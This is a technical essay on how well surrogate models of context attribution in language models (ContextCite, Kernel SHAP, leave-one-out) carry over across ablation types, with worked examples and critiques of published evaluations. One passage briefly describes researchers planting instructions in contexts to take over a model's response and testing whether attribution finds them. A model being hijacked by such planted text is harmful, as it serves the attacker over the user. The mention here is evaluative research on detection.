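*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) repeats a criticism by Ju and colleagues, who argued that tests based on changing the input mostly measure how similar an explanation method is to the test, while treating the test as the ground truth. If a surrogate learns from removals and is also tested on removals, a high score may show only that the surrogate agrees with the test.

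Attribution scores are meant to describe the effects of removing sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge a source by how the response changes without it, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* defines a model as influenced by some tokens if removing them would substantially affect what it generates. On this definition, predicting the effects of removal is the right test, because those effects are not a proxy for some hidden quantity called "use".

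This answer seems right, though incomplete. A surrogate that predicts the effects of new removals captures something true about the language model, and someone who wants only that needs no further justification. There is also some evidence that the definition tracks what people care about. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in contexts to take over the model's response, and ContextCite gave its highest score to the planted text more than 95% of the time. ContextCite wasn't given the location of that text, so fitting to ablations could not guarantee success. However, a sentence that takes over a response has an unusually large effect, which makes it easier to find than most sources.

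The definition still doesn't specify which removals count, and removing A has no single effect if the effect depends on what else is missing. In the example with sentences A, B and C, removing A from the full context has no effect, but removing it when B is already missing lowers the log-odds by 4. Least squares on half-removals gives the average, a drop of 2, which is also an effect of removing A.

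Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that this gap is inherent in the idea of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if its claims about the model are accurate, but a list of scores could be read as a prediction of how the output will change, a ranking, or a way of selecting the most important features. They break each test down into three choices: which changed inputs to compare, what counts as a favorable response from the model, and how to combine the results. They also prove that for any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, there is a model and an input for which the two measures rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

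Shanklin and colleagues take their main example from consumer credit. A US lender that rejects an application must state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed finding these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. Their method uses Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds of default among factors such as credit history, then names the largest contributors. Shanklin and colleagues show that the factors this method names also score highest on a removal test. The test replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values, weights the groups as Kernel SHAP does, and correlates the fall in the score with the share of the named factors that each group contains.

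The procedure is therefore optimal by a standard derived from the procedure itself, which gives a rejected applicant no reason to accept the result. Zhou and Shah note that anyone can build such a standard for any method, for instance by scoring explanations on how close they are to the method's own output. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the justification has to come from the setting, including the rules on what the notice must disclose and the notice's purpose of helping applicants correct errors or improve an application. The official guidance gives two examples of acceptable methods. One compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, and the other with all applicants. These could produce different reasons for the same refusal.

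Users of context attribution also have different questions. An editor deciding whether to cut one doubtful sentence needs to know the effect of a single removal, which is what Liaw and colleagues estimate. A reader who wants to check an answer against three cited sentences needs to know whether those three are enough. Hardly anyone wants to know what would happen if a random half of the article were removed. Half-removals are popular because they give precise estimates of average effects from few runs, which is a good reason to fit on them but a weaker reason to test only on them. If the language model is close to linear in the sources, the weights will also be accurate for the removals that matter to the editor and the reader. Otherwise, someone has to test the surrogate on those removals.

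## Does a good score on random half-removals carry over to other ablations?

In a long context, random half-removals almost never resemble the editor's single cut or the reader's three cited sentences, so a good held-out score on them may not carry over to either.

### Where random masks fall

Keeping each source with probability 1/2 makes all masks equally likely, and nearly all masks of a long context keep about half of the sources. With 100 sources, the number kept averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5. About 96% of masks keep between 40 and 60 sources, and the chance of keeping 95 or more is about 6 in 10²³.

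In a short context of five documents, however, 19% of random masks remove one document or none, so a set of 32 fitting masks includes about six such masks. The share falls to about 1 in 50,000 with 20 sources and about 1 in 130 million with 32 sentences, the average for a CNN DailyMail article.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call their surrogate global because it is meant to hold for arbitrary ablations. That seems too generous when the context is long, because nearly all the ablations used to fit the surrogate remove about half of the context.

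The gap matters less if only a few sources affect the response. Suppose that only two sentences out of 100 matter. A quarter of all masks keep both, a quarter keep only the first, a quarter only the second, and a quarter neither. The other 98 sentences make no difference, so a mask that keeps the two that matter gives the same log-odds as the full context. The fitting data then contain everything needed to predict the effect of removing one sentence, although a linear surrogate can still predict it incorrectly.

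### Two passages with the same fact

As in the earlier case, passages A and B state the same fact. This time, the log-odds of the response are 4 if the context contains at least one of them and −4 if it contains neither. The variable a is 1 if A is kept and 0 if it is removed, and b is defined the same way for B.

Least squares on half-removals gives the surrogate −2 + 4a + 4b.

| Passages kept | Actual log-odds | Prediction | Error |
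|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | −2 | 2 |
| A only | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| B only | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Both | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The log-odds have a variance of 12 and the mean squared error is 4, so the held-out R² is again 0.67 and the correlation is 0.82. Many users would accept a surrogate with these scores.

If the editor removes A from the full context, the surrogate predicts a fall from 6 to 2, which would divide the odds of the response by about 55. In fact nothing changes, because B is still there. If the editor removes both passages, the surrogate predicts a fall of 8, from 6 to −2. The size of that fall is exactly right, although both predicted values are off by 2.

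A test at a higher keep rate would reveal the problem. If each passage stays with probability 0.9, both remain in 81% of masks, one in 18% and neither in 1%. The correlation falls to 0.43 and R² to −5.3. The surrogate is still off by 2 on every mask, so the RMSE is 2 at any keep rate. R² falls because the response almost always has its fact, which reduces the variance of the log-odds from 12 to 0.634. The squared error of 4 was a third of the variance and is now about six times as large as it.

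If we instead fit the surrogate at a keep rate of 0.9, each passage gets a weight of 0.8 and the intercept is 2.48. The next table compares the two surrogates.

| Surrogate | R² at keep rate 0.5 | R² at keep rate 0.9 | Predicted fall without A | Predicted fall without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted at 0.5 | 0.67 | −5.3 | 4 | 8 |
| Fitted at 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Actual fall | | | 0 | 8 |

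The second surrogate is nearly right about the effect of the single removal but badly underestimates the effect of removing both A and B. No linear surrogate can get both right, because its weights for A and B would each have to be zero and also add up to 8. With an added term for the pair, the surrogate −4 + 8a + 8b − 8ab is exact on all four masks and therefore at every keep rate.

Because correlation and the LDS ignore the scale of the weights, both surrogates get the same scores on them at every keep rate.

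### What a weight means at each keep rate

The example follows a general rule. If masks keep each source independently with probability q, then with enough masks, unpenalized least squares gives source j the weight

$$w_j(q)=\mathbb{E}_q[g\mid v_j=1]-\mathbb{E}_q[g\mid v_j=0]$$

The surrogate's weight on source j is the average effect of keeping that source when each of the others is kept with probability q. As q approaches 1, the weight approaches the leave-one-out effect. As q approaches 0, it approaches the effect of source j as the only text in the context.

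The table shows these weights for four simple cases. In each one, the log-odds are 4 when the model has what it needs and −4 otherwise.

| What the response needs | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular passage | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Either of two passages | 7.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both of two passages | 0.8 | 4 | 7.2 | 8 |
| Any one of ten passages | 3.1 | 0.02 | below 0.001 | 0 |

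A surrogate fitted on random half-removals gives two passages the same weights whether either one is enough to produce the answer or both are needed. A second fit at a keep rate of 0.9 would distinguish the two cases. Weights that shrink at the higher rate suggest that the passages repeat each other, and weights that grow suggest that the model combines them.

The second fit needs more masks, because a mask that removes few sources carries little information about most of them. The variance of an estimated weight is roughly proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the keep rate. If the residual variance stays the same, matching the precision of half-removals takes about 2.8 times as many masks at q = 0.9 and about 25 times as many at q = 0.99.

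The last row of the table shows a failure in the other direction. Only one half-removal in 1,024 deletes all ten copies of the fact, so 97% of sets of 32 masks contain no such mask. In those sets the log-odds are always 4, so the surrogate has zero weights. It predicts every held-out result perfectly and is right about the effect of removing any one passage, but its prediction for removing all ten is off by 8.

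### When half-removals do limit the error elsewhere

A small held-out error gives some protection if few sources matter. Suppose the response depends on only k sources and the surrogate gives all the others a weight of zero. Half-removals produce each combination of the k sources with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Let ε be the RMSE over all masks, r_full the error on the full context and r_j the error after removing source j alone. Then

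$$\varepsilon^2\ge 2^{-k}\left(r_{\text{full}}^2+r_j^2\right)\quad\Rightarrow\quad |r_{\text{full}}-r_j|\le 2^{(k+1)/2}\,\varepsilon$$

The left side of the last inequality is the error in the predicted effect of removing source j. With two relevant sources and an RMSE of 0.2, the surrogate can be wrong about a single removal by at most 0.57 in log-odds. With ten relevant sources and the same RMSE, the limit is 9, which is too loose to be useful. In the duplicate example, there are two relevant sources and the RMSE is 2, so the limit is 5.7, and the actual error is 4.

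The limit also requires the true RMSE. An estimate from 32 masks can miss rare combinations, as the ten copies show.

The count of relevant sources that Cohen-Wang and colleagues reported, which was usually small, is not a reliable choice for k because repeated facts make it too low. They removed one source at a time, so in the duplicate example neither passage would qualify and the count would be zero. Repeated facts are also a main reason that half-removal scores may not carry over.

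The argument also assumes that irrelevant sentences have no effect. Some may distract the model, and deleting fifty of them might make the remaining evidence easier to find. A's effect could then differ between a half-empty context and the full one, even if no other passage repeats A. Only a test that removes just a few sentences from the full context would detect this.

### Uniform masks against Kernel SHAP's weighting

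The best direct evidence on context attribution comes from a comparison that changes the weighting of the fitting masks. Kernel SHAP gives a mask v that keeps |v| of d sources the weight

$$\pi(v)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|v|}\,|v|\,(d-|v|)}$$

There are $\binom{d}{s}$ masks that keep s sources, so together they get a weight of (d − 1)/(s(d − s)). With 100 sources, the masks that remove a single source have a total weight of 1, compared with 0.04 for the masks that keep exactly 50. Masks that remove one to five sources get 23% of the total weight, and masks that keep one to five get another 23%. Masks that keep between 40 and 60 get only 8%, compared with 96% under uniform sampling.

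Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the uniform and Kernel SHAP weightings by the top-k drop. The uniform fit did better, most clearly with few ablations, even though Kernel SHAP gives much more weight to masks that remove only a few sources.

This is encouraging because the ranking from half-removals held up on ablations far from those used to fit it. The advantage was larger with few ablations, which suggests that precision was at least part of the reason. A mask that removes one sentence out of 98 gives almost no information about the other 97, so with 32 masks, a fit that relies on such masks will be noisy. A precise estimate of a slightly wrong average effect may then rank sources better than a noisy estimate of the right one.

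However, the top-k drop doesn't test the size of the weights. Kernel SHAP also did better than ContextCite on this measure in Pan and colleagues' comparison, so the uniform fit's advantage doesn't seem to hold in general.

None of the context-attribution results described so far come from testing a surrogate at a different keep rate from the one used to fit it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report no LDS or RMSE for a second keep rate. Testing at a second rate would take little compute, because each extra mask requires only one run of the model.

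### Evidence from data contributors

Researchers who attribute a model's behavior to its training data have come closer to this experiment. Datamodels remove a fixed fraction of the training examples, so their users have to choose that fraction. In *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024) varied both how they computed the scores and the fraction used for testing. They studied how much credit each contributor of training images deserves for the quality of an image generator. This setting differs from context attribution, and each ablation requires training a model again.

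For one experiment they used 20 classes of small images from CIFAR-100 and treated each class as one contributor. They measured quality with the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognizes clear and varied objects in the generated images. They computed three kinds of scores from retrained models:

- Leave-one-out scores use models trained without a single contributor.
- Banzhaf values average a contributor's effect over all subsets of the others, counting each subset equally. This is the quantity that an unpenalized fit to half-removals estimates.
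- Shapley values come from a regression on 500 subsets drawn by Kernel SHAP's rule. The regression also forces the scores to add up to the difference between the full and the untrained model.

They then measured the LDS on 100 new subsets that kept a quarter, a half or three-quarters of the contributors, and repeated this for three sets of subsets.

| Scores | LDS with 1/4 kept | LDS with 1/2 kept | LDS with 3/4 kept |
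|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Banzhaf | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Shapley | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The Shapley scores carried over well. Their LDS varied by only 0.06 across the three test fractions, even though Kernel SHAP's rule mostly draws subsets of other sizes. The test subsets have 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 contributors. Only about 10% of the subsets drawn by Kernel SHAP's rule have one of those sizes, and about 30% contain either a single contributor or all but one.

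The other two rows are harder to explain by the choice of subsets. Leave-one-out did not do best with three-quarters kept, and the Banzhaf values did not do best with one half, as they would have if closeness to the test subsets decided the result. On half-size subsets, the Shapley scores had almost twice the LDS of the Banzhaf values. Well-estimated Banzhaf values should be hard to beat there, because least squares finds the best linear prediction for the distribution of subsets it is fitted on.

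Estimation error is a more likely explanation. When Lin and colleagues computed Shapley scores from 100 subsets instead of 500, the LDS was 0.44, 0.49 and 0.51 at the three fractions. Using five times as many subsets changed the LDS by more than 0.2, far more than changing the test fraction did. The randomness of training also adds noise to leave-one-out scores. Context ablations avoid this noise, so leave-one-out should be more reliable for contexts than this table suggests.

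Shapley scores carried over better in some experiments than in others. For a generator of celebrity faces, the LDS was 0.32, 0.29 and 0.32 across the three fractions. For a generator of paintings by 258 artists, with an automatic beauty rating as the outcome, it was 0.53 and 0.52 at the two lower fractions but 0.24 with three-quarters kept, where the 95% interval was a wide ±0.14. Removing a quarter of so many artists may change the generator so little that random differences between training runs hide the effect.

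These tests are also far from answering the editor's question. Keeping three-quarters of 20 contributors still removes five. LDS values could be nearly equal at all three fractions even if the weights were much too large at one of them.

Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026), in *SurrogateSHAP*, used a different surrogate, gradient-boosted trees. They drew subsets of contributors by Kernel SHAP's rule, fitted the trees to the results and computed Shapley values from the trees. On held-out subsets with half the contributors, these values had a higher LDS than scores from the other methods tested, including one from the earlier study by Lin and colleagues. They report that this lead also held on subsets with one quarter and three-quarters of the contributors. The tree-based scores also beat scores from a linear Kernel SHAP regression on the same subsets, in the datasets where they compared the two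 directly.

An artificial test helps to explain why. Lu and colleagues defined functions of ten players whose exact Shapley values they could compute. When the players' effects simply added up, linear regression recovered the values almost perfectly. When pairs and triples of players interacted, its error after 512 evaluations was 0.085, compared with 0.010 for the trees. So a surrogate that can represent interactions may estimate even single scores better, at least with enough data, though most context-attribution budgets are much smaller than 512 runs. In the duplicate example, such a surrogate could learn from half-removals that removing A alone does nothing.

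### Changing how the text is removed

The ablation method can also change while the masks stay the same. ContextCite deletes a source, AT2 blocks attention to it in every layer and head, and SPEX and ProxySPEX replace it with a placeholder. A surrogate fitted with one method predicts the log-odds under that method, and another method may give different log-odds for the same mask.

Deleting text can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. Suppose a user asks whether John ever visits San Francisco and the model answers that the text doesn't mention it. Deleting the sentence about Charlie creates apparent evidence that John does, which makes the original answer less likely. The deleted sentence therefore gets a high score,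 even though it contains no information about John. Replacing it with a placeholder would leave a visible gap, and the model might then be unsure who "he" is, so the same sentence could get a much lower score.

Blocking attention would not necessarily solve this problem. If no later token can attend to the sentence about Charlie in any layer, the model again receives only the first and third sentences. The main difference from deletion is that the remaining tokens normally keep their original positions, leaving a gap. A method that blocks only the response's attention to the removed sentence would behave differently, because the word "he" could still attend to that sentence and carry information about Charlie to the response.

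The details of the deletion rule matter too. In HotpotQA, Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep a document's title as long as any of the document's sentences remains. For a four-sentence document, a random half-removal deletes the title one time in 16, while removing a single sentence never does. If the title contains the answer, the model loses the answer only when all four sentences are removed. This creates the same kind of non-linearity as a repeated fact, even if the sentences have nothing in common.

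AT2 offers indirect evidence that some changes of this kind are harmless, since it worked for whole sentences after training on token-level ablations. A random token mask leaves a 20-token sentence intact only about once in a million draws, and removes it completely just as rarely. The training ablations therefore removed scattered tokens, while a sentence ablation removes long runs of tokens. But AT2 learns how much weight to give each attention head, not how much each sentence contributes, which probably makes its coefficients less sensitive to this difference. The main text of *Learning to Attribute with Attention* does not compare blocking attention with deleting text.

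The study of image generators by Lu and colleagues includes a clearer change of removal method. To avoid retraining, they fitted their trees to a substitute, in which the finished generator stayed unchanged but produced images only for the labels of the contributors in each subset. They then tested the resulting attributions on models retrained on subsets. For the 20 image classes, the substitute's quality scores differed from those of retrained models by about 7% of their range, and the LDS was 0.80 for the Inception Score and 0.51 for a second quality measure. For fashion photographs, the difference was about 27%, and the LDS was 0.32 and 0.43 on two other measures. The datasets differ in many ways, but the pattern is what we would expect if scores carry over better when the two kinds of removal agree.

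Before fitting a surrogate, one can check whether the two removal methods agree on a given context by running the same few masks with both and comparing the log-odds. If the log-odds differ by 2 on a typical mask, a single surrogate can't be accurate to within 0.5 for both methods.

### A grid of fits and tests

A full experiment would fit surrogates to several kinds of ablations and score each surrogate on all the other kinds. For each kind, it should test every surrogate on the same ablations and report the RMSE, since R² also changes with the spread of the model's outputs. The fits should use enough masks to keep estimation error small, or a noisy surrogate could be mistaken for one that fails to carry over.

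If the sources' effects are additive, all the surrogates should do about equally well in every column that uses the same removal method. If many facts appear in more than one source, the surrogate fitted to half-removals should overestimate the drop from removing a single source, and the one fitted at a keep rate of 0.9 should underestimate the drop when most of the text is removed. In the third row of the grid, each mask gets its own keep rate, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so every number of kept sources is equally likely.

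| Fitted to | Tested on half-removals | Tested on single removals | Tested with only the top k sources kept | Tested on the same kind of masks with another removal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-removals | Whether a linear surrogate predicts new masks of the usual kind | Whether average effects predict the result of one cut | Whether predictions hold when little text remains | Whether the weights depend on how half the text disappears |
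| Keep rate 0.9 | Whether effects near the full context persist after heavy removal | Whether masks with several gaps can replace one run per source | Whether predictions extend from a nearly full context to a nearly empty one | Whether the removal method matters when there are only a few gaps |
| A new keep rate for each mask | How much accuracy at one half is lost by covering every size | Whether weights averaged over all sizes are accurate enough for one cut | Whether the same weights also work for short contexts | At which sizes the two removal methods begin to disagree |

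## What can a surrogate miss while passing every ablation test?

A surrogate could do well in every cell of this grid and still mislead its user. Every cell compares the surrogate with what one language model does when text is missing from its context. The tests therefore can't reveal influences that remain when text is removed, such as what the model learned in training. They also can't reveal side effects of removing text if the ablations used to fit the surrogate have them too.

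### Knowledge the model already has

Suppose a model assigns an answer log-odds of −2 without a passage in its context and 3 with it. After further training on that passage, the log-odds are 3.9 without it and 4 with it. A surrogate for the first version gives the passage a weight of 5, and a surrogate for the second gives it 0.1. Both surrogates are exact and pass every held-out test, although the passage supports the answer equally well in both cases.

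Trinh and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity documents and compared each with its original version. Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six text segments. Three segments come from the fine-tuning documents and three from a collection the models did not see during fine-tuning. GPT-4o rated candidate passages for relevance and rewrote the six selected passages as a single connected document. Fine-tuning raised accuracy without context from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B, so both models had clearly learned the material.

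The study tested ContextCite and three other methods. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out. TracLLM searches for influential groups of segments, using the effects of removing a group and of supplying it alone. TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the response and the context.

To test each ranking on the original model, Trinh and colleagues measured accuracy with no context (A_none), with the full context (A_full), with only the top k segments (A_top) and with only the others (A_rest):

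$$\text{Util}=\frac{A_{\text{top}}-A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{none}}},\qquad \text{RmI}=\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{rest}}}{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{none}}}$$

Util measures retention and RmI measures removal. If accuracy is 40% with no context, 80% with the full context, 70% with the top segment alone and 60% without it, Util is 0.75 and RmI is 0.5. Their geometric mean, called BCS in the study, is 0.61.

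Unlike the top-k drop, these ratios don't reflect changes in probability that leave the chosen answer the same. They also depend on whether the answer is right. If a segment led the model to a wrong answer, a contributive method should rank it first, but doing so would tend to lower both ratios.

The next table gives results for Qwen3-32B. Consistency compares the rankings before and after fine-tuning. The LDS column comes from a different dataset, HotpotQA.

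| Method | Util, k = 1 | RmI, k = 1 | Consistency | LDS on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| AttriBoT | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| TracLLM | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| TokenShapley | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.11 |

The low RmI values probably reflect overlap between segments, since GPT-4o chose all six for their relevance to the same question. TracLLM had the highest BCS in seven of the nine combinations of model and k.

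The paper doesn't report confidence intervals or the number of questions behind these ratios. However, 21 of the 24 Util and RmI values for Llama-3-8B are multiples of 1/16 rounded to two decimals, such as 0.06, 0.19 and 0.38. Only 17 of the 101 two-decimal values from 0 to 1 are. This pattern would arise if the full context raised the number of correct answers by exactly 16. One question would then change a ratio by 0.06, and an RmI of 0.38 would differ from one of 0.50 by two questions. The three exceptions are TokenShapley's Util values, which may come from a separate run.

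All 24 values for Qwen3-8B are multiples of 1/43 after rounding. The accuracies without context also match 27/64 and 49/64 for Llama-3-8B, and 50/93 and 90/93 for Qwen3-8B. Many other sample sizes would match those percentages, but together these matches suggest that the ratios were computed from dozens of questions rather than 1,987. Small differences between methods on Llama-3-8B are therefore weak evidence. TracLLM's lead on Qwen3-8B is more credible, because its RmI at k = 1 is 0.44 and ContextCite's is 0.21, a difference of about ten questions.

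### Should the ranking survive fine-tuning?

The consistency measure is rank-biased overlap, which compares the top d segments of two rankings at every depth d and gives the first few ranks the most weight:

$$(1-\rho)\sum_{d\ge1}\rho^{\,d-1}\,\frac{\text{number of segments in both top-}d\text{ lists}}{d},\qquad \rho=0.5$$

The score ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across models and methods. Two random orderings of six segments share on average a fraction d/6 of their top d segments, so their expected score is 0.31 to 0.33, depending on how one treats depths beyond six. Some of the reported values are barely higher than that.

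Trinh and colleagues regard low consistency as a failure, which fits their view that a passage deserves credit even for facts the model already knows. But scores meant to show what the text changed should change with the model. Where fine-tuning changed the order of the removal effects, a method that kept its old ranking would be wrong about one of the two models.

A value near chance is still surprising, since half the segments came from documents the model had not trained on. Fine-tuning may have changed the answers, so the two rankings might explain different responses. Segments with small effects could also swap ranks for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. Repeating the comparison with a model fine-tuned on unrelated documents would show how much of the change comes from the relevant knowledge.

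The scores did fall after fine-tuning for the three methods that use response probabilities. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, but that doesn't make them a better guide to the use of known facts. When Trinh and colleagues used each method's scores to label segments as already learned or new, the best result, from TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B, was 52%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

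That test seems too hard for any removal-based score. It used only questions the fine-tuned model could answer without context, so the model may have needed neither kind of segment. The labels also record which collection a segment came from, not whether the model used it.

The study's LDS results were very different. On TyDi QA, HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail, ContextCite had the highest LDS for all three models, between 0.77 and 0.97, while TracLLM scored between 0.64 and 0.82. Trinh and colleagues take the change in ranking as evidence that likelihood-based tests miss part of what matters. The change may also come from the data, because they computed LDS and top-k drops on ordinary datasets but BCS and consistency on WMDP-Cyber++. Computing LDS on WMDP-Cyber++ would help settle this.

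The top-1 drops should also be read with care because AttriBoT only approximates leave-one-out. For Llama-3-8B on TyDi QA, ContextCite's drop was 64.2 and AttriBoT's was 38.9. Exact leave-one-out always finds the largest possible drop at k = 1, so AttriBoT's approximation must have missed many of the most influential sentences there. On Qwen3-8B, AttriBoT's drop was larger, 99.8 against ContextCite's 61.7.

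The disagreement matters in practice when someone uses removal effects to train a model. SelfCite, which Trinh and colleagues mention, rewards citations based on these effects. A model that already knows a fact gets little reward for citing a passage that states it, even if the passage is exactly what a reader wants.

### When an earlier sentence carries the fact

A surrogate can also miss a source because the model has already repeated the source's information earlier in the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The birth year comes from the context. ContextCite attributes the second sentence by rescoring it with the first left in place, so the model can still get the birth year from the first sentence when a mask removes it from the context.

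Suppose the first sentence of a model's response gives a birth year and the second gives an age. The model writes 1990 with probability 0.98 when the context includes the year and 0.02 when it doesn't. Once it has written 1990, it gives the age as 34 with probability 0.95 in either case. A surrogate for the second sentence therefore gives the birth year in the context a weight of zero, even though the age depends on it through the first sentence. Held-out ablations confirm this weight because they also leave the first sentence in place. The top-k drop misses the dependence for the same reason.

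To include the indirect effect, the first sentence has to be free to change. Writing s₁ and s₂ for the two sentences, the probability of the second under mask v is

$$p(s_2\mid v)=\sum_{s_1}p(s_1\mid v)\,p(s_2\mid s_1,v)$$

If only a birth year of 1990 leads to an age of 34, this probability is 0.93 with the source and 0.019 without it, a fall of 6.5 in log-odds. Estimating the sum for real responses means sampling new text under each mask, which takes more computation and adds noise.

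Scoring both sentences as one statement is simpler. The total then includes the effect on the birth year, but the user can't tell which sentence the effect belongs to. Another option is to treat the first sentence of the response as an extra source that masks can remove. But the response and the context would then state the same fact, and a linear surrogate handles such repetition badly.

This problem is probably worse for models that write out their reasoning before an answer. The reasoning may determine the final line almost regardless of the context, so a surrogate fitted only to that line could be accurate while giving every passage a weight near zero.

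### Deletions that change meaning

In the earlier example, deleting a sentence about Charlie made "he" refer to John and gave the deleted sentence a high score. A held-out test can't detect this, because each test mask that deletes the sentence also makes "he" refer to John. One way to check is to replace "he" with "Charlie" in the original context and refit the surrogate. If the sentence's score falls to nearly zero, the original high score came from the pronoun.

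WMDP-Cyber++ may have a version of this problem because GPT-4o added transitional phrases between the segments, so deleting one segment could leave a phrase that refers to missing text.

A broader objection is that ablated contexts also differ from the text a model normally receives. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal argue that if a single trained model's output changes when words are deleted, the deletion caused the change. They therefore reject a common version of the objection, that nobody can tell whether the missing information or the strange input caused a fall in performance. Their argument holds even though a different model, trained on such inputs, might react differently.

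Their own objection is that people expect importance scores to reflect what a model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike anything in training, the output may depend more on the random starting weights and other training settings. In their example, someone trains a classifier to judge the sentiment of single words and explains each judgment by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation then depends on the classifier's output for that token, which never appeared in the training data.

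One experiment tested small classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from before 2020, by removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in each input at random. Training new classifiers that also saw shortened copies of each input with the original label improved accuracy on shortened inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on full inputs by 0.7 points on average.

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Hase and colleagues used random search to find words whose removal lowered the classifier's confidence. Confidence fell by an average of 55.8 points for ordinary classifiers and 31.6 for those trained on shortened inputs. They see this difference as evidence that unusual inputs distort removal scores. They may be right, but training on shortened inputs also taught the classifiers to keep their answers when words are missing, so we would expect a smaller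 fall even without any distortion.

The objection seems weaker for whole sentences in a language model's context. Language models often receive search snippets, excerpts and cut-off documents, and an article with half its sentences deleted still consists of normal sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also got better answers from shortened contexts, which suggests that missing text doesn't generally confuse a model. However, they kept the most relevant sentences, while a random mask can leave a sentence that begins with "however" and has nothing before it.

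Deleting words is riskier. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed all nouns from language-understanding tests for the open model OLMo 3. The 32-billion-parameter version kept 70% of its performance on one test and 23% on another. Much of this loss is legitimate, since nouns carry information the tasks need. The paper also tested whether putting five examples without nouns in the prompt would help OLMo 3 adapt. These had no consistent advantage over five normal examples, so prompting doesn't seem to replace the extra training that worked for older classifiers. Retraining would change the model the surrogate is supposed to explain.

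### Can one model's scores explain another?

If a commercial model doesn't provide probabilities, or hundreds of runs would cost too much, a user might run the ablations on a smaller open model that gives the same answers. Liaw and colleagues list such proxy models among existing ways to estimate leave-one-out scores.

The open model is also called a surrogate in this setting, but unlike a regression on masks, it isn't fitted to the model it is supposed to explain. A regression on the open model's ablations could have a held-out R² of 1 and still be completely wrong about the other model, for instance if the open model takes the answer from sentence A and the other model takes it from sentence B.

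In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how often such disagreements occur. They compared 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 3,270 BoolQ prompts. They deleted one sentence at a time from the whole prompt, including the instructions and the question, and recorded the change in log P(true) − log P(false). These log-odds are between two possible answers, while ContextCite's are between the original response and everything else the model might have written.

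For each of the 55 model pairs, Chlenski and colleagues computed the squared correlation between the models' log-odds (prediction agreement) and between their leave-one-out effects (attribution agreement). The table gives the medians.

| Prompts | Prediction agreement | Attribution agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
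| Both models right, answer "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both models right, answer "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The first row suggests that models agree more on answers than on the reasons for them, but the other rows weaken that conclusion. When prompts whose correct answer is "true" are pooled with those whose correct answer is "false", the log-odds form two clusters, and two models get a high correlation just by choosing the same answers. Among prompts with the same correct answer, most of the gap between agreement on answers and agreement on reasons disappears, and it reverses where both models are right.

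Attribution agreement, at 0.451, is still far from complete. Random variation between runs explains little of the shortfall, because every pair could still reach at least 0.913 if that variation were the only limit. Part of the agreement doesn't depend on the passage. When Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's effects among segments with the same role, position, correct answer and model answers, the median agreement was still 0.175. Most of that remaining agreement came from deleting the question, which moves both models away from their original answers.

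For passage sentences alone, the observed agreement was 0.404 and the shuffled agreement was 0.017, so the models respond to some of the same content. But at 0.404, predicting one model's effects from another's would leave a typical error of about 77% of the effects' standard deviation, even after the best rescaling. For single-word deletions from the whole prompt, the median agreement was 0.168.

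An open model's own scores can indicate when it is a better guide to which sentence another model relies on. Chlenski and colleagues ranked prompts by how much Qwen2.5-14B's answer depended on its most influential passage sentence. GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence on 82% of prompts in the top third, compared with 47% of the others. In the top third, picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question matched GPT-4o's most influential sentence 63% of the time, and a random pick would match 29% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify prompts where the two models relied on the same sentence.

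Agreement was much weaker when GPT-4o or another target model was wrong and Qwen was right. Even in the top third, the two models shared a most influential sentence only 40 to 49% of the time, about the same as on the other prompts. An open model is therefore least useful for explaining these errors, which a user may particularly want to investigate.

A surrogate can also go out of date. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in five repeated runs, but its leave-one-out effects correlated at 0.925 with those collected about two months earlier. Chlenski and colleagues attribute such differences to changes in the hosted models. The result of a held-out test applies to the model that was running at the time, and a provider may change that model without changing its name.

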